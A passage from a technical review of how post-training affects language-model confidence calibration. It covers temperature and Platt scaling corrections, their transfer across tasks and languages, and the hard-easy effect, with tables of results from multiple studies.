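SFT was clearly the best on all three measures. Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but in their averages only DPO's discrimination got worse, and ECE fell with both methods. On HellaSwag, for instance, GRPO reduced ECE from 0.18 to 0.14 because accuracy rose from 80% to 85% while confidence stayed near 100%.

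SFT corrected the starting model's overconfidence, but GRPO and DPO did not. The model had already gone through similar reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what GRPO or DPO does to a well-calibrated model.

The tasks also differ in a way that the ECE values don't show. Xie and colleagues published the mean confidence and accuracy in each of ten bins, so we can calculate the overconfidence gap in percentage points. Four of the seven tasks show the range of these gaps.

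| Model | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | HellaSwag (sentence endings) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | +15 | +18 | +7 | +18 |
| After SFT | 0 | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| After GRPO | +12 | +14 | +5 | −5 |
| After DPO | +11 | +10 | +5 | 0 |

The starting model was overconfident on all seven tasks, so its overconfidence was general in a loose sense. GRPO training left it overconfident on mathematics but made it slightly underconfident on trivia, even though confidence was measured the same way on both.

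Mean confidence can be close to accuracy even when there are large errors at low and high confidence. After GRPO, the least confident half of the trivia answers had a mean confidence of about 0%, but 24% of them were right. The most confident 40% were almost all at 100%, and 89% of them were right. Training had pushed confidence to both extremes, so the model was underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second.

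Such extreme values make a threshold almost useless. Xie and colleagues let a model look up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a look-up from only 25% to 31% for the starting model, but from 2% to 84% after SFT. The two models gained about the same accuracy at a similar number of look-ups, so the main benefit of better calibration was control over how cautious the system was.

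### When supervised fine-tuning harms calibration

The good result for SFT seems to contradict its poor results elsewhere. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on two general instruction datasets, then tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has the same multiple-choice questions in 42 languages.

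| Model and instruction data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 32.6% | 37.2% | 0.051 | 0.317 |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu 3 | 32.6% | 35.9% | 0.051 | 0.185 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 35.4% | 37.2% | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu 3 | 35.4% | 39.1% | 0.041 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 43.1% | 43.9% | 0.023 | 0.071 |
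| Llama 3.1-8B, Tulu 3 | 43.1% | 44.0% | 0.023 | 0.073 |

Calibration got worse in all six cases, but by very different amounts. Confidence rose even in languages the instructions probably didn't include. In Yoruba, for example, it rose while accuracy stayed the same. Fine-tuning in a few languages therefore changed confidence in many others without a matching change in accuracy.

Results were more mixed on a second benchmark, MMLU-ProX, which has 29 languages and up to ten options per question. Calibration got worse for Gemma and Llama but improved slightly for Mistral, from an ECE of 0.150 to about 0.13. Accuracy also rose more than on GlobalMMLU, by up to 12 points for Gemma. So confidence often rises without a rise in accuracy, but not always.

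The choice of data probably explains much of the conflict with Xie and colleagues' results. SFT uses the same penalty as pretraining, so it rewards calibrated probabilities on the kind of text it trains on. Xie and colleagues trained on the tasks they tested and included examples in which the model judged right and wrong answers, whereas Huang and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on exam questions. Data can't be the whole explanation, though, because *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* found that SFT models were much better calibrated than GRPO models even on data unlike the training examples.

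Repetition may also matter. Each training instruction usually comes with one reference answer, and with repeated training on that answer, a model can lower its training loss by becoming certain of it. Xie and colleagues trained for 1,600 steps of 32 examples, which is only about one and a half passes through 35,000 examples. *Confident in a Confidence Score* covers up to ten passes, over which the average token probability tended to rise with each pass whether or not the answers improved. When Llama 3.1-8B was trained to answer questions about short passages, confidence rose on 53% of the test answers from one pass to the next, but confidence and quality both rose on only 8%.

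The same study reports that agreement among samples drifted towards underconfidence. This may again be because the researchers did not reverse the sign of their measure, a variance, which normally falls as the samples agree more.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, label smoothing, supports the idea that certainty about a single reference answer is the problem. Developers train the model to give a small part of the probability to other tokens. With 10% smoothing, Gemma's ECE on GlobalMMLU after training on OpenHermes was 0.044, instead of 0.317 without it, and its accuracy was almost the same.

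### Using the pretrained model to repair its successor

If post-training mostly changes how confident a model is, the pretrained version may still give a useful estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Tan and colleagues tested this by giving each post-trained model's answers to its pretrained version and averaging the probabilities it assigned to each answer's tokens. The method doesn't need answers marked right or wrong. The table shows the ECE of the post-trained model's own confidence, then the ECE of the pretrained model's confidence in the same answers.

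| Questions | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Olmo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.17 → 0.03 | 0.34 → 0.11 | 0.21 → 0.03 |
| MMLU | 0.11 → 0.04 | 0.26 → 0.04 | 0.25 → 0.05 |
| WebQuestions | 0.38 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.20 | 0.36 → 0.16 |
| Natural Questions | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.44 → 0.23 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.32 | 0.45 → 0.21 |

The pretrained model's confidence was better calibrated than the post-trained model's in all 15 cases. In all three model families, its calibration was good on TriviaQA and MMLU but still far off on Natural Questions and SQuAD. Using the pretrained model's confidence therefore helped on every task but didn't fix calibration on all of them. The remaining error doesn't directly contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, because the pretrained models here judged answers they had not written.

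Repairing calibration with the pretrained confidence sometimes did more than lower confidence. On MMLU, Llama's Brier score was 0.147 with the pretrained confidence and 0.202 with a temperature fitted on answers marked right or wrong, even though ECE was nearly the same. The pretrained confidence must therefore have separated right from wrong answers better. On TriviaQA the two Brier scores were almost equal, so fitting a temperature would have worked about as well.

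Running a second model for every answer takes a lot of compute, so Tan and colleagues also trained a small program to reconstruct the pretrained model's internal activity from that of the post-trained model. Each of the program's outputs is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant (a linear transformation). The pretrained model's last layer then turns these outputs into probabilities. The average ECE was 0.186 with this method and 0.164 with the full pretrained model. A more complex, nonlinear program did only slightly better than the linear one.

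Since such a simple transformation is enough, post-training must preserve the information behind the pretrained model's confidence, even though the post-trained model's own probabilities no longer reflect it well. The transformation also carried over between sets of questions. For Llama, training it on one set and applying it to another left ECE practically unchanged on average, while a temperature fitted on one set gave an ECE 0.089 higher on another set than on its own. The pretrained model's estimate carried over along with its errors on the harder sets.

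### Confidence during a long solution

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer could measure confidence at several points. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, examined how three training methods affect confidence before, during and after the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one collection of mathematics problems with SFT, reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were.

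Confidence measured before a model starts reasoning could help identify problems it will fail to solve. Confidence measured afterwards could help choose among many solutions to the same problem. The researchers compared a vote among all of a model's solutions with a vote among the tenth in which it was most confident, and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
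|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning had the least useful confidence before reasoning and the most useful afterwards. Its AUROC before reasoning was 0.320, well below the chance level of 0.5, so it tended to be more confident about the problems it went on to fail. The AUROC was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks.

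When the researchers used confidence to stop weak solutions early, the SFT model did best at an intermediate cutoff. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a difficult school math competition, rose from 18.8% to 26.9% when they kept only 30% of the tokens. The distilled model's confidence was useful early in a solution, but later it was higher for wrong solutions than for right ones.

Li, Du and colleagues conclude that calibration is not a single global property of a model. But they measured discrimination rather than calibration, and they compared points within a solution rather than different kinds of task. Some of the differences also depend on few problems. More than half of the average gain from confidence after reinforcement learning comes from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems.

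Within mathematics, the part of a solution where confidence is useful seems to carry over between benchmarks. The study used AIME 2024 to choose which part to measure for each model, then kept that choice for the other three benchmarks. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, this was the last 40% of each solution. On all three benchmarks, a vote among the most confident 5% of solutions was more accurate than a vote among all of them, by 1.5 to 14.7 points.

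## Whether one correction works for every task

If one correction works for every task, a developer can fit a single temperature on some tasks and use it on the rest. One temperature per model often removes much of the overconfidence that post-training leaves. But it rarely calibrates the model on every task, and on some tasks no temperature can.

### How temperature and Platt scaling work

For a multiple-choice question with option scores z_k, a temperature of T gives the probabilities

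p_k = e^(z_k / T) / sum over options j of e^(z_j / T)

A stated confidence comes without scores, so the correction applies to the confidence c itself. Let logit(c) = ln[c / (1 − c)], the logarithm of the odds. The corrected confidence is

c_T = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit(c) / T))

At T = 2, temperature scaling takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The square root is 3 to 1, so the corrected confidence is 0.75. A confidence of 0.6 becomes about 0.55, and 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature.

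The answer at 0.9 still ranks above the answer at 0.6, because larger odds always have a larger square root. Every other temperature also preserves this order, so AUROC cannot change. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* proves that if a developer accepts only answers above a threshold, the sets of answers that thresholds can select are the same before and after the correction. Temperature therefore can't reduce the errors among a given number of accepted answers.

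The order can change slightly when a question has more than two options and the confidence comes from their probabilities. Suppose the options of one question have probabilities 0.60, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.13, and those of another have 0.52, 0.46, 0.01 and 0.01. At T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.41 and 0.45, so the second answer now ranks higher. The model still picks the same option on each question, so its accuracy stays the same.

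Temperature affects discrimination more when the model also samples its answers at the new temperature, because the answers change. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. For Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a fitted temperature raised the AUROC of one measure based on these groups from 0.57 to 0.78. The fitted temperature generally did better than a method that sets a separate temperature for each token. Lamb and colleagues call their temperature global because it applies to every token of an answer, but they fitted it separately on each set of questions, so their result doesn't show that one temperature suits every task.

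Platt scaling adds a second number:

c_P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × logit(c) + b)))

Here a has the same effect as 1/T, and b moves every confidence up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = −1.5, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.40. Temperature scaling can't do this because it never moves a confidence across 0.5. Platt scaling also preserves the order of the answers if a is positive.

### One temperature for a preference-trained model

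In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that an early preference-trained model was overconfident, and that a constant temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the overconfidence. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) tried the same temperature on Meta's Llama-2-Chat 70B, using seven benchmarks that ranged from school science to detecting toxic comments.

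Using the same temperature for every task was a strong baseline. Fitting a separate temperature for each task, with only five labeled examples per task, sometimes left calibration worse than no correction. He et al. still considered a single temperature suboptimal, because the best value could differ greatly between tasks.

Another of their experiments suggests why a shared temperature works as well as it does. They trained a small Llama model on the trivial task of picking the option that matched a given word. The model then became overconfident on MMLU, although the task had nothing to do with exam subjects. When they trained only the answer format, confidence on MMLU stayed close to that of the pretrained model. Training a model to choose answers on one task can therefore sharpen its probabilities on others, and a shared temperature can undo the part of this change that all tasks share.

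The researchers chose the temperature that brought the chat model's option probabilities on a task as close as possible to those of its pretrained version. This was the only method they tested that improved calibration on all the tasks. It depends on the pretrained model being well calibrated, and each task still needs its own temperature.

### Predicting the temperature for a new task

A developer often has questions from a new task but no marked answers. For such cases, *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) trains a small neural network to predict the right temperature from the questions alone.

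1. The researchers collect questions with known answers from many tasks and run them through the language model, which stays unchanged.
2. For each question, the small network takes the model's internal activity just before the output and computes a positive number.
3. The average of these numbers over a batch of questions from one task is the proposed temperature for that task.
4. The program divides the model's scores by this temperature and computes the usual training penalty on the correct answers. It adds a penalty for temperatures far from 1.
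5. Training adjusts the small network to reduce the total, then moves on to a batch from another randomly chosen task.

For a new task with N questions, the prediction is

T_new = (1 / N) × sum of f(x_n)

where x_n is the model's internal activity on question n and f is the trained network. The step needs no answers and slows the model by about 0.5%.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-Chat 7B. For each of the 57 MMLU subjects, they trained the network on the other 56. They also tested it on six question sets with free-text answers from the MRQA collection, where they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct.

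| Correction | ECE, MMLU | ECE, MRQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.127 |
| One temperature fitted on other tasks | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Temperature fitted on the task's own marked answers | 0.062 | 0.029 |

The last row shows the best result that adjusting the temperature could achieve. One shared temperature achieved 71% of the possible improvement on MMLU and 57% on MRQA, while Thermometer achieved 92% and 63%. So for Llama-2-Chat, most of the error that temperature could correct on MMLU's exam questions was common to all subjects, and much of the rest was predictable from the questions.

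By contrast, using one temperature for all MMLU subjects hardly helped LLaMA-65B. That model had no post-training, so it probably had less overconfidence across subjects for a shared temperature to remove.

A network trained to predict temperatures for the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. A network trained on MMLU worked on BIG-bench, a more varied collection of tasks, and vice versa. But when the researchers both trained and tested on BIG-bench tasks, Thermometer was not statistically significantly better than one shared temperature for Llama-2-Chat. On MMLU, an ordinary temperature fitted to about 30 marked answers from the new task was as good as a predicted one.

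### When no temperature works

The 2026 evidence on stated confidence is less favourable. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* covers eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. For each of the 22 model-benchmark pairs, the study fitted corrections on 200 questions and tested them on the rest.

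The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, which changes a stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.91, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which changes it to 0.56. For Gemma3-4B, the best temperatures were 3.24 and 57.8, which change 0.90 to 0.66 and 0.51. Stated confidence was high on both benchmarks but accuracy was lower on TruthfulQA, so confidence had to be reduced more there, which required a higher temperature.

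For some pairs the required correction lies beyond what any temperature can do. Suppose every stated confidence is above 0.5. Its logit is then positive and stays positive after division by any temperature, so every corrected confidence is also above 0.5. If accuracy is below 0.5, the model must remain overconfident. ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so

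ECE ≥ mean corrected confidence − accuracy > 0.5 − accuracy

Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so its ECE stays above 0.276 at any temperature. The best temperature left it at 0.283, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060. In 8 of the 22 pairs, the search for the best temperature reached its upper limit of 100, and in five of those eight, the remaining ECE was within one percentage point of the theoretical minimum.

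Platt scaling improved calibration in all or nearly all of the 22 pairs. In these eight, however, AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, so stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, and Platt scaling could do little more than replace each confidence with the model's accuracy on the task. Such a correction is no use on another task. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 66.5% of ARC-Challenge questions and 42.9% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, so a confidence that matched its accuracy on the first would be about 24 points too high on the second.

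### Moving a threshold to another task

Many developers need only a confidence threshold above which the model can answer without human review. The study chose thresholds that kept the error rate on ARC-Challenge at or below 20% and applied them to TruthfulQA, first using the original confidences and then after fitting a temperature on each benchmark.

| Model | Accepted, uncorrected | Errors, uncorrected | Accepted, corrected | Errors, corrected |
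|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | – |

All five models exceeded the limit. The two Qwen models made few enough errors on ARC-Challenge that a threshold could accept almost every answer. The same threshold still accepted almost every answer on TruthfulQA, so the error rate among accepted answers was close to each model's overall error rate.

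Using a separate temperature for each benchmark nearly solved the problem for Gemma3-12B, although the model then answered only about a third of the questions. It didn't help Llama3.1-8B, whose AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.52. At that level, confidence is barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so no threshold can remove many errors without also removing most of the right answers.

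### The missing comparison

The study's comparison of shared and separate temperatures left out one temperature per model, the option that matters most for a shared correction. The comparison used the 14 model-benchmark pairs for which the search had found a temperature below its limit. The published values for those pairs give an average ECE of 0.224 without correction. The average fell to 0.157 with one temperature for all pairs and to 0.072 with a separate temperature for each. The study concludes that knowing the model halves the error, but the temperatures that halved it were fitted to both the model and the benchmark. An ECE near 0.07 with one temperature per model would mean that each model has a correction that works on both benchmarks, while an ECE near 0.15 would mean that the correction is specific to each pair.

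The published temperatures suggest that, for at least some models, the right correction depends on the task. For Qwen2.5-7B, one task's temperature turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.91, and the other's turns it into 0.56. Any single temperature would therefore be far off for one task or somewhat off for both. But the study's text gives both temperatures for only two models, and these may be unusual.

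Thermometer includes the missing kind of comparison for one model, Llama-2-Chat 7B. A single shared temperature specific to that model achieved most of the possible improvement on MMLU. The two results are compatible because MMLU subjects share a format and a source, whereas ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA differ in how often they mislead a model. Thermometer also took confidence from option probabilities, while the other result used stated confidence. Tan and colleagues' results fall in between, with an ECE 0.089 higher when they applied Llama's temperature to another set of questions.

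### New tasks and new languages

Two studies from November 2026 examine decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Companies use them to route requests or block harmful ones, so a program often acts on the probabilities without a person checking them. Both studies test whether a correction still works when the language changes, and one also tests whether it works when the task changes.

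In *Zuse*, a single fitted temperature gave the largest model an ECE of 0.016 on all questions pooled together. The average ECE across the 11 question sources was higher, at 0.035, because pooling let overconfidence on some sources cancel underconfidence on others. The temperature reduced ECE on seven sources but not on the other four.

The best temperature for each source ranged from about 0.25 to 2.5. On a yes-or-no question, a temperature of 0.25 would turn a confidence of 0.80 into 0.996, and 2.5 would turn it into 0.64. All three model sizes were overconfident on exam and quiz questions and underconfident when judging whether sentences were grammatical. A shared temperature can't fix both, because it would have to lower confidence on the questions and raise it on the grammar judgments.

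By contrast, the largest model's overconfidence gap hardly varied between 26 European languages. Its standard deviation was 1.5 points, and chance alone would produce about 1.4. The study therefore advises developers to recalibrate for each new task, with less need to do so for each new language. This evidence is weakened because almost every model comes from a single training run, the same questions also guided the choice of models, and the author's company sells Zuse.

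In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect of language. They tested 25 decision models in 14 languages on 17 kinds of task, and compared each language with English on the same questions. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower, so overconfidence was about 1.6 points higher. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Malay to 3.5 in Swahili.

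Differences in tasks and languages explain most of the disagreement with *Zuse*. *Zuse* compared languages only on Belebele, a reading test, and SIB-200, a topic classification test. Du and colleagues also found that overconfidence grew little on those two, by 1.7 and 0.1 points. It grew by 5.9 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, 4.7 on toxicity and 4.2 on exam questions. Their effects in German, French and Spanish were also small, less than one point, and *Zuse* could hardly have distinguished effects of that size from chance.

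The studies suggest that a change of task usually matters more than a change of language. In *Zuse*, the gap differed by 16 points between the most overconfident and the most underconfident source. For the 25 models, average ECE ranged from 0.072 to 0.098 across languages, but from 0.021 to 0.138 across kinds of task. Differences in accuracy explain some of the variation across tasks.

Task and language also interact. Overconfidence grew by 11.6 points on safety questions in Swahili and by 8.4 on knowledge questions in Tamil, much more than the average for either language. A developer therefore can't simply add a correction for the language to a correction for the task. The language effect was 1.9 points on questions that people had translated or written, and about zero on those that a language model had translated.

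### Reusing an English temperature

Du and colleagues also tested a shared correction directly. They fitted a temperature for each model on 500 English answers, applied it to the other 13 languages, and compared it with temperatures fitted on 500 answers in each language.

| Models, by the pretrained model they use | ECE, no correction | ECE, English temperature | ECE, own-language temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
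| Gemma 4 (13 models) | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3.8 (8) | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3.5 (2) | 0.048 | 0.136 | 0.089 |
| Combinations of two models (2) | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| All 25 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.029 |

On average, the temperature fitted on English overcorrected in other languages, turning 2.7 points of overconfidence into 2.1 points of underconfidence. This is surprising because the models were more overconfident outside English on matched questions, so the English correction should have been too weak. Some of the overcorrection may come from a change of task, because the fitting used all the questions available in each language and the mix of benchmarks differed between languages.

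The English temperature also worked fairly well for most of the models, though the overall average obscures this. Without the two models based on Qwen3.5, the average ECE of the other 23 fell from 0.040 to 0.030 with the English temperature and to 0.024 with a separate temperature for each language. Reusing the English temperature gave these models more than 60% of the improvement that separate temperatures did. It worked about as well as a temperature fitted on 100 marked answers in the language itself.

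The researchers conclude that no single temperature helps the Qwen3.5 models. But a temperature of 1 changes nothing and would have kept the models' ECE at 0.048, so the researchers must have fitted the temperature to a measure other than ECE. The models' poor result may be due to that choice as much as to the languages.

Thresholds transferred less well than temperatures. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy on accepted answers in English gave 92.6% on average in the other languages and 90.0% in Tamil, twice the English error rate. Recalibration can restore 95% accuracy but not the number of answers accepted. AUROC fell from 0.895 in English to 0.853 on the same questions in Tamil, so more right answers had confidence as low as that of wrong answers. With a threshold fitted for Tamil, the models could answer only 60% of the questions without a person's help, compared with about 86% in English.

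## How task difficulty shapes stated confidence

A correction fitted on one task often fails on another, which suggests that a model is miscalibrated in a different way on each task. But a single rule for all tasks can produce the same result if confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose a model's average stated confidence c on any task depends only on its accuracy a there:

c = 0.6 + 0.3 × a

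| Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.72 | +0.32 |
| 0.70 | 0.81 | +0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.885 | −0.065 |

The gap is 0.6 − 0.7 × a, so the model is overconfident when its accuracy is below about 86% and underconfident when it is higher. The model therefore has no shared level across tasks, even though the tasks differ only in how hard they are for it.

The same correction could still work on every task. If the model gives all its answers within a task the same confidence c, the formula (c − 0.6) / 0.3 gives the right value on each task, turning 0.72 into 0.40 and 0.885 into 0.95. In practice this correction would be fragile, because dividing by 0.3 magnifies every departure from the rule. If confidence on a task were 3 points higher than the rule predicts, the corrected value would be 10 points too high.

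### Why confidence changes less than accuracy

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, think the simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Difficulty affects accuracy directly but affects confidence only through a person's imperfect sense of how hard the test is.

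Consider a student who usually gets 86% and has only a rough impression of the next test. The student's best estimate lies somewhere between 86% and what the impression suggests:

c = m + k × (x − m)

Here m is the usual score, x is the impression, and k is the weight that the impression deserves. If the impression equals the true score plus random noise, the estimate with the smallest average squared error uses

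k = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

When m is 0.86 and k is 0.3, the average estimate follows the rule above. The student makes the best use of poor evidence, but the estimates are still too high on hard tests and too low on easy ones. When k is 0, the impression carries no information and confidence is the same on every test, as with the earlier model that gave 80% for both trivia and arithmetic.

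The choice of tests can therefore make a model look overconfident. Under this rule, mean confidence matches mean accuracy on tasks with an average accuracy of 86%, but on harder tasks with an average accuracy of 60%, mean confidence would be 78%. Michael and colleagues think that hard questions explain part of the overconfidence they found, but that models also lack relevant knowledge with no sign that it is missing.

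### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues registered their plan before the study and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On multiple-choice questions, each model wrote some reasoning, then gave a probability for every option. They compared the models only on questions that every model had answered in a usable form.

Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%. The published values for the separate sets give lower averages (81% and 72% if every question counts equally) but the same 9-point gap. The table shows averages over the 11 models, with gaps calculated before rounding.

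| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic problems from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a given answer is right | 52% | 69% | +17 |

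The first four sets fit the hard-easy effect, with underconfidence on the two easy sets and overconfidence on the two harder ones. Llama 3.1-8B was the only model overconfident on the easy sets and was also the least accurate on both. For HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers and made about half of them false, so its 52% doesn't measure how hard the questions were for the models.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Four of the models solved 95–97% of the logic problems, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven solved 37% on average, with an average confidence of 78%. Confidence minus accuracy was therefore −2 points in the first group and +41 in the second. Accuracy differed by 59 points between the groups and confidence by 16, which is about 0.27 points of confidence for each point of accuracy.

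### Changing the difficulty and nothing else

Sets of questions that differ in difficulty usually also differ in subject and format. Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. In a typical question, the model is told that an American man has lived to at least 25. It has to guess how old he will be when he dies and state how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the person's sex, the minimum age or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

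The researchers didn't need to know when anyone actually died, because official US life tables give the true chance that a guess of g is within r years:

p = sum over ages i from g − r to g + r of S_i × q_i

S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone of that age and sex dies before the next birthday. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest p that any guess could achieve. Most of the models guessed nearly as well as possible, with an average p of about 54%, compared with 57% for the best possible guesses. Their miscalibration therefore came almost entirely from the confidence they stated.

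With a margin of 1 year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Between these margins, the true chance rose by 82 points and stated confidence rose by 46.

To compare models, the researchers calculated how steeply overconfidence grows with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The invented rule has a slope of 0.7. The six chat models averaged 0.732, while the five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.168. If difficulty rises by 0.5, overconfidence grows by about 37 points for the chat models and 8 for the reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly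 changed with difficulty.

Some models may have memorized the life tables. Another model, acting as a judge, found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from GPT-o3. When the researchers kept only answers without any signs of memorization, the average slopes hardly changed (0.197 and 0.728), but fewer than 50 questions remained for each of these three models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test because it showed almost no signs of memorization, and its slope was still only 0.18.

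But the same model's confidence responded poorly to difficulty on the logic problems. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 53% on LifeEval, where the true chance averaged 54%, and 81% on the logic problems, where it was right 42% of the time. One likely reason is that a LifeEval question includes the margin, which makes its difficulty visible, while a logic problem contains few signs that the model's reasoning will go wrong. If so, how well confidence follows difficulty depends partly on the task.

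### Questions that are obviously hard

The hard-easy effect can reverse when a question is obviously impossible. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included 50 questions that depend on facts a model has no way to know, such as the color of a particular street kiosk on a particular day. The best-calibrated models were slightly underconfident on these questions, although the effect predicts strong overconfidence. They tended to state 25%, the chance that a blind guess among four options is correct, and were right more often than that.

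Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst calibrated of the 15 models (ECE 0.344 over all questions), was also slightly underconfident on these questions, but it was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions about the exact wording of famous books. A single rule based on accuracy can't produce this pattern, because the model was underconfident on the questions where such a rule would make it most overconfident.

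Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, which fits a shared level of confidence, but the underconfidence was slight. Its ECE of 0.069 means it was too cautious by at most 7 points on average. With 50 questions of each type, chance could have affected whether gaps this small showed underconfidence or overconfidence.

The test is less informative about the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, which often declined to quote from copyrighted books. The researchers scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Random answers are right 25% of the time, so the refusals make these models look better calibrated than they are.

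A model can recognize an impossible question without being able to judge smaller differences in difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models could identify the hardest problems as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked how often they succeeded. Adding a misleading detail hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy.

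Newer models can still state almost the same high confidence throughout a test. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in most of its answers. In the clean version of the test, those answers averaged 98.5% confidence and 82.9% of them were right. With the evidence buried, the figures were 98.4% and 81.4%. Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, was close to calibrated in the clean version and mildly overconfident in the buried one.

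On research mathematics, one recent model's confidence gave some indication of which problems it could solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers excluded 13 after an audit, and the model attempted the other 87. Its estimates predicted success with an AUROC of 0.714, even though it had already left out the problems it rated least promising.

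### Comparing tasks at equal accuracy

The decisive test is whether a model's gap still differs between tasks on which it is equally accurate. Yang and colleagues recommended equalizing accuracy when comparing models, and the same logic applies to tasks. We can write the mean confidence of model m on task t as

c_mt = level_m + slope × a_mt + task_t + rest_mt

The first term is the model's general level of confidence, and the second is its response to difficulty. The third raises or lowers every model's confidence on a given task. The fourth is what remains for one model on one task. If a single rule explains everything, the last two terms differ from zero only by chance.

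The results of Michael and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. Four of their models were between 94% and 99% accurate on each of three sets, so a single rule predicts nearly the same confidence on all three. The table shows the confidence the models stated.

| Model | Logic problems (LSAT-AR) | Science trivia (SciQ) | Reading questions (SAT-EN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 93.4% | 87.1% |
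| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 95.4% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.5% | 93.4% | 88.5% |
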